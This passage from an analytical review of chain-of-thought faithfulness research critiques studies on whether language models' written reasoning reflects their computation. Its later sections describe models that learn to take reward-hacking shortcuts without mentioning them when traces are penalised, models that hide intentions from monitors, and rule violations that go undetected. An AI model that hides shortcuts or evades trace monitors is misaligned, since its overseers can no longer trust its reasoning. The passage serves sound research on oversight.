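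| o4-mini | 87.5% | 24.4% | at least 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 91.3% | – | – |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' answers don't depend on the reasoning steps they write, but that reinforcement learning made o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 use theirs. The high figures may be unreliable. When o4-mini saw a film review to classify as positive or negative, along with one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would match about half the time. Many replies may have been empty, cut off or misread by the software that extracted the answers.

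An error of this kind had already affected the study's news-classification task, where faulty software made Claude's accuracy appear to be 27% and its dependence on single steps 73%. The corrected figures were 86% and 3.5%. In medicine, Gemini and Nemotron show a combination similar to Claude's uncorrected figures, with high dependence and accuracies of only 42% and 26%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute Gemini's low accuracy to wrong conclusions rather than extraction errors, but unstable answers would also produce high dependence, because they change easily when a sentence is removed.

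Redundancy could also explain Claude's low figure. The patient's skin, kidneys and recent procedure all point to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them might not change the answer even if Claude had used all three. Claude also still had the question, which describes the blood test even when the sentence about white blood cells is removed from the reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule redundancy out with a formula. If a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so

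k ≤ 1/N

where N is the share of removals that change the answer. For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, N is 0.001, so k is at most 1,000. They instead conclude that k must be at least 1,000 and reject redundancy as implausible. But two routes are enough to make N zero, as in the earlier example of the tubes, where either calculation gives 58 ml.

Some of their other results support the explanation that individual steps are redundant. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, yet removing one step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Writing out the steps therefore helped, although the model rarely needed any particular one. The answer may also have stayed the same because the remaining text stated it. In another experiment, Claude's answers changed 3% of the time when an invented review contained one clue and 35% of the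 time when it contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

Redundancy can't explain all of the results, since removing a step from a chain of three or four sums changed Claude's answer only 7% of the time. Claude could probably redo those sums from the question. A better medical test would remove a finding from both the question and the reasoning, then remove several findings together. The existing results show that Claude could usually give the same diagnosis without any one sentence of its reasoning, but they don't show how it first reached that diagnosis.

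### Rebuilding a formula from its explanation

In November 2026, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, proposed a way to check whether an explanation of a formula is accurate:

1. PySR finds a formula that fits a set of data.
2. A language model, Llama 3 8B, describes the formula in words.
3. A second copy of the model turns the description back into a formula.
4. A program compares the two formulas at 200 points. The explanation passes if they never differ by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the data.
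5. If it fails, the first model writes a more detailed description, up to five levels of detail.

Explanations passed in 84.0% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 62% to 100% across five datasets.

This procedure tests whether the explanation agrees with the formula, but not whether it describes how the formula was found, because PySR found the formula before the language model was given it. Mayrhuber and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the formula, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. In the Langmuir example, the model that recognised the answer and the model that derived it would both pass.

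An explanation can also pass the check when the formula is wrong. On one dataset, PySR's formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation in the data, but 90% of the explanations passed. On another, PySR found a product of two variables instead of the longer true formula, and every explanation passed. The check is still useful for catching explanations that support a different formula from the one the model submitted.

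### Right answers with wrong derivations

A derivation can also contain false steps and still end in the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists checked most of the 237 solutions, language models checked all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements.

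Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. In eight of these, the model made the mistake while exploring an idea or corrected it later. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. These counts are approximate, because the human and language-model checks agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time.

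One of the two was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked whether the mute would raise or lower the resonance frequency. The model argued that it would go down because the amplitude falls. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds weight, so the model's answer was right by luck.

If the model did reason from the amplitude, its solution faithfully records mistaken reasoning. The study can't show whether the model did, because it checked the written steps against physics, not against the model's computation. The models also wrote these solutions as part of their answers, so any reasoning they did beforehand may have used different steps.

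Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to help a reader find such errors. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check the solutions with and without the correct answer. Seeing it raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but brought no improvement when the answer was right and the reasoning contained an error. Checking the numbers can also miss errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a planted step that misstates a rule but uses the numbers from the correct one. The step passes every automatic check, and only some of the language models that judge the reasoning detect the error.

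## Can stated reasoning be made more faithful?

A model can learn to write a correct step and then ignore it. To study how this happens, Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained small transformers from scratch on short chains of arithmetic, which let them control every example the models saw (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, 2026).

### Learning to skip a step

Each training example had a question, one written step and an answer:

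2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The written step is 18 − 19, which gives 96 because the arithmetic is modulo 97. After writing it, a model can get the answer by doing this subtraction or by going back to the question and doing both operations again. If the training examples contain no errors, both methods always give the right answer, so training does not directly favour either. To find out which method a model used, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number. If the step becomes 30 − 19, a model that uses it will answer 11, while a model that ignores it will still answer 96.

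Models trained on error-free examples used the step. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favours the simpler of two rules that work equally well, and getting the answer from the step takes only one operation. When they made the questions harder by adding a third operation, models kept using the step under conditions where they had previously ignored it.

The researchers added errors to the training examples by randomly replacing some numbers in the questions and reasoning steps, but kept the answers to the original questions. Models used the reasoning step as long as its error rate stayed below a threshold, which depended on the error rate in the questions. Above that threshold, they soon began to ignore the step.

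If 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps contain an error, a model that relies on the step will be right about 90% of the time, and one that relies on the question about 99% of the time. In this experiment, the model relied on the step at first. Later, its prediction became close to a random guess whenever the question and the step disagreed. By the end of training, it relied on the question. When 10% of both contained errors, the model's predictions stayed close to random guesses in cases of disagreement. When 10% of the questions but only 1% of the steps contained errors, it kept relying on the step.

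Longer training can therefore make a trace less faithful if the question predicts the answer better than the steps do. Worked solutions that contain an intermediate error but reach the right answer are a realistic example. But these models had only three layers and wrote a single step, and the researchers did not use reinforcement learning. The experiments show one way that unfaithful steps can arise, but not how often this happens in large models.

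Wang and colleagues also report that shortcuts make models rely less on the step, but this result is doubtful. Their test counts how often the answer stays the same after a random change to the step. The questions have the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, so when c is 0 the answer is always 0, and changing the step has no effect even on a model that uses it perfectly. Across the three values of c that they treated as shortcuts (0, 2 and 19), such a model would give the same answer about half the time on average.

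### Asking for a faithful trace

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a faithful trace. Hase and Potts (2026) tried four such prompts on Qwen3-235B in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. One asked for general principles and another for an exhaustive account of the model's reasoning. The third gave Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and the fourth described the test the trace would have to pass.

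In the test, the question contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the trace and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. The score combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

If the second model detects 36% of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms, the score is 60%. If every trace attributes the answer to the hint, the second model detects all the influenced answers but the score is zero.

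The prompt that described the test worked fairly well, which suggests that the model could to some extent detect when a hint had determined its answer. Even so, the model scored 25 points lower with the best prompt than after the training described in the next part. Instructions hardly change gpt-oss-120b's reasoning style, so Hase and Potts varied its reasoning effort instead. Its score stayed roughly flat, so writing more did not make the model more open about the hints.

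The false-alarm rate matters because prompts can easily raise it. Mehta's instruction to report hints produced perfect detection, but also apparent reports in 68.2% of trials without a hint. If that figure is right, a score of this kind would be only √(1 × 0.318), or about 56%. A scientist reading such a trace would learn little from its statement that a hint was present.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

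Counterfactual Simulation Training, the method that Hase and Potts propose, uses the same test to train the model:

1. The researchers write pairs of questions that are identical except that one contains a hint.
2. The model answers both, writing a trace each time.
3. A second model sees the question with the hint, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the hint. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
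4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to say that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a trace that leads to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The procedure then repeats from step 2, for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the quantity that training reduces is

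−R log p(faithful trace) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful trace))

where p is the probability that the model gives to a trace and its answer. The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the second model, compared with seeing the answer alone.

The method trains models to disclose a hint's influence, but they may keep following hints as before. In one question, a woman said she had eaten the last donut after her husband said he was saving it. She asked whether this was wrong and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it a minor matter and agreed with her, without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but said it would adjust its response to match her view and still gave the answer she wanted.

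On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, the score for gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. (These figures are not quite consistent, because the rise in detection alone would raise the score by more than 50 points.) Predictions from the answers alone did not improve, so the gain came from the text of the traces.

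The gains also extended to new hints and questions. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of hint out of training, and on MMLU questions with these hints the trained model scored 81%. A version that used reinforcement learning without rewriting levelled off at about 67%. That version's average trace also grew from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions, including medical ones.

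This is good evidence that the models learned more than a fixed phrase, because a model that blamed every hint would have raised many false alarms. But a model might still have learned a rough rule, such as admitting a hint's influence when the question is hard, without any access to what had happened in its own computation. That rule would score well on the test whenever it gave the right prediction.

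Other results suggest that the improvement is narrow. Some hints argued against an option, for example with a comment marking it as incorrect. Training on such hints raised Qwen3-235B's score only from 53% to 57%, while the score for hints in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. A model that had become generally more open about its reasons should have improved substantially on both.

Hase and Potts also trained models on questions without hints. The second question was a variation on the first, such as one with "most" changed to "least", and the second model had to use the trace to predict the answer. Accuracy rose by only one or two points on most sets and not at all on MMLU. On two of the sets, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative traces. Training on one kind of pair also did not help with the other. Jia and colleagues' training based on information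 flow did better in one respect, since their model learned to mention hints without seeing any in training.

Researchers could apply the method to formula recovery by using the label "adsorption" as the hint. The second model would read the derivation and predict which formula the first model would propose for the same numbers without the label. A trace that presented Langmuir's law as inferred from the data alone would lose points if the first model needed the label to find it. But the published tests all used two-option questions, and predicting an answer to those is much easier than predicting a formula.

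### Taking a majority vote

A common way to raise accuracy is to have a model answer the same question several times and choose the most frequent answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether this also makes reasoning more faithful, using 100 school mathematics problems. Mehta counted a trace as faithful if its answer differed from the model's direct answer, and the score is the share of faithful traces.

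| Model | Accuracy, one trace | Accuracy, vote of five | Score, one trace | Score, five traces | Score, 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several traces. But each trace was a separate attempt at the same prompt, so Claude could not have known how many others there would be. More attempts should make the average score more precise without raising or lowering it. The jump from 0.270 to 0.891 is therefore probably due to a problem with the measurement.

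An accuracy of 74.3% can't come from 100 complete problems, so some results may be missing. The single-trace accuracies of GPT-5.2 and Claude are also surprisingly low for school mathematics, which suggests that the software may have misread some answers. A misread answer would usually differ from the direct answer and so count as faithful.

Even with perfect data, the score would measure whether the model needed its trace, not whether the trace was accurate. Mehta considers one way voting could still help readers. If unfaithful traces lead to scattered answers, the traces behind the winning answer should be more faithful than the rest. The study did not test this because it averaged over all the traces.

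### Training for consistency with what the model says

Ordinary training scores each response separately, which hides some failures. A response that agrees with a user may look reasonable until the same model gives another user the opposite answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers score groups of related responses instead. They call the aim self-consistency, a name other researchers use for majority voting.

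In its simplest form, the proposal adds a term to the usual training goal:

maximise (ordinary training score) + λ × (average of φ)

where φ is 0 if a group of responses is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters. To apply this to reasoning traces, the developer finds the factor that the trace presents as decisive, changes it in the question and asks the model again. The responses are consistent if the new answer is what the trace would lead a reader to expect.

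A model might justify Langmuir's law in its trace by saying that 1/y plotted against 1/x gives a straight line. If the developer then supplies data for which that plot is curved and the model proposes Langmuir's law again, its behaviour conflicts with its stated reason and φ is −1. Training can remove the conflict by changing either the stated reason or the behaviour. The model could start to say that it chose the law because of the label, or it could start to check that the plot is straight before choosing.

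Pres and colleagues also apply the idea to scientific discovery. A model that predicts the positions of planets would have to state the rule behind its predictions, and a program would check that the rule gives the same positions. The rule has to be simpler than the model, or it would explain nothing. But this check has the same weakness as rebuilding a formula from its explanation, since the rule can match every prediction even if the model computes its predictions another way.

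Pres and colleagues note that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers, so consistency training would need to be combined with training for helpfulness. Consistency training might also make models less accurate on tasks that require flexibility, though they accept that some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if the model became easier to audit. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made a model more likely to agree with users. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a model can become more consistent by settling on the wrong behaviour.

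The argument for scoring related responses together is sound, since a single trace can't show what the model would have done if the question had been different. Hase and Potts's results are some of the best evidence that such training works. But their models did not transfer what they had learned from one kind of paired question to another, which gives reason to doubt that the training would generalise widely.

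### When a penalty reaches the trace

Training on the text of a trace can also make it less faithful. In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The penalty affected a small training run that was not part of any released model.

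During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

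Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the traces, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though this comparison rests on one small run of each kind. The rise in shortcuts is harder to attribute to the penalty, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also encourage them.

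To see why a penalty has this effect, suppose a group of attempts is scored by GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. A solution earns 1 point for passing a test, and a trace that discusses a shortcut loses half a point.

| Attempt | Points for the test | Penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the trace | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
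| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.22 |

Training makes the silent shortcut more likely and the honest failure less likely because the shortcut scores higher, even if the model has no intent to hide anything. An honest solution would score as well as the silent shortcut, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model usually fails without a shortcut.

The penalty can separate the text from the computation only if the model can take the shortcut without writing about it. If the shortcut requires a long written plan, removing the plan should also prevent the shortcut. Simple shortcuts, such as returning the value that a test expects, need no written plan. In formula recovery, penalizing traces that mention a remembered law could also separate the text from the computation, because the model could still recall Langmuir's law in a single pass through its layers and would lose nothing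 by writing a derivation instead.

An OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, had already studied the effect of deliberately including such a penalty. A second model that read the traces was good at catching shortcuts, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored. Adding its verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models when the training pressure was light, but under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions. The blogger thezvi explains this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which argues that developers should never train on the trace.

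Developers can break that rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of its training environments.

Counterfactual Simulation Training also rewards the text of the trace, but it made models mention hints more often. Google's penalty depended only on the words in the trace, so a model could avoid it by leaving out the penalized words. Hase and Potts compared the trace with the model's answer to a second question, so omitting a decisive hint usually led to a wrong prediction of that answer and a lower score. This discourages omitting only the influences that the second question tests, so a model could learn to disclose a professor's opinion and still omit a remembered formula.

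Keeping the trace out of the reward avoids the direct pressure to hide things, but Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that rewards can still distort it. Suppose a model gets 10 points for completing a task and loses 30 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule, which happens 20% of the time. If it can't complete the task within the rule, breaking the rule gets it 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points on average, while obeying gets it none. Traces containing a reason why the rule doesn't apply will tend to lead to the higher score, so training will make them more common even though the reward doesn't score the traces. Editing such a trace might well change the model's decision, because the argument does lead to the action. That test would show that the model used its stated reasons, but not that training had favoured those reasons because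 they led to higher scores.
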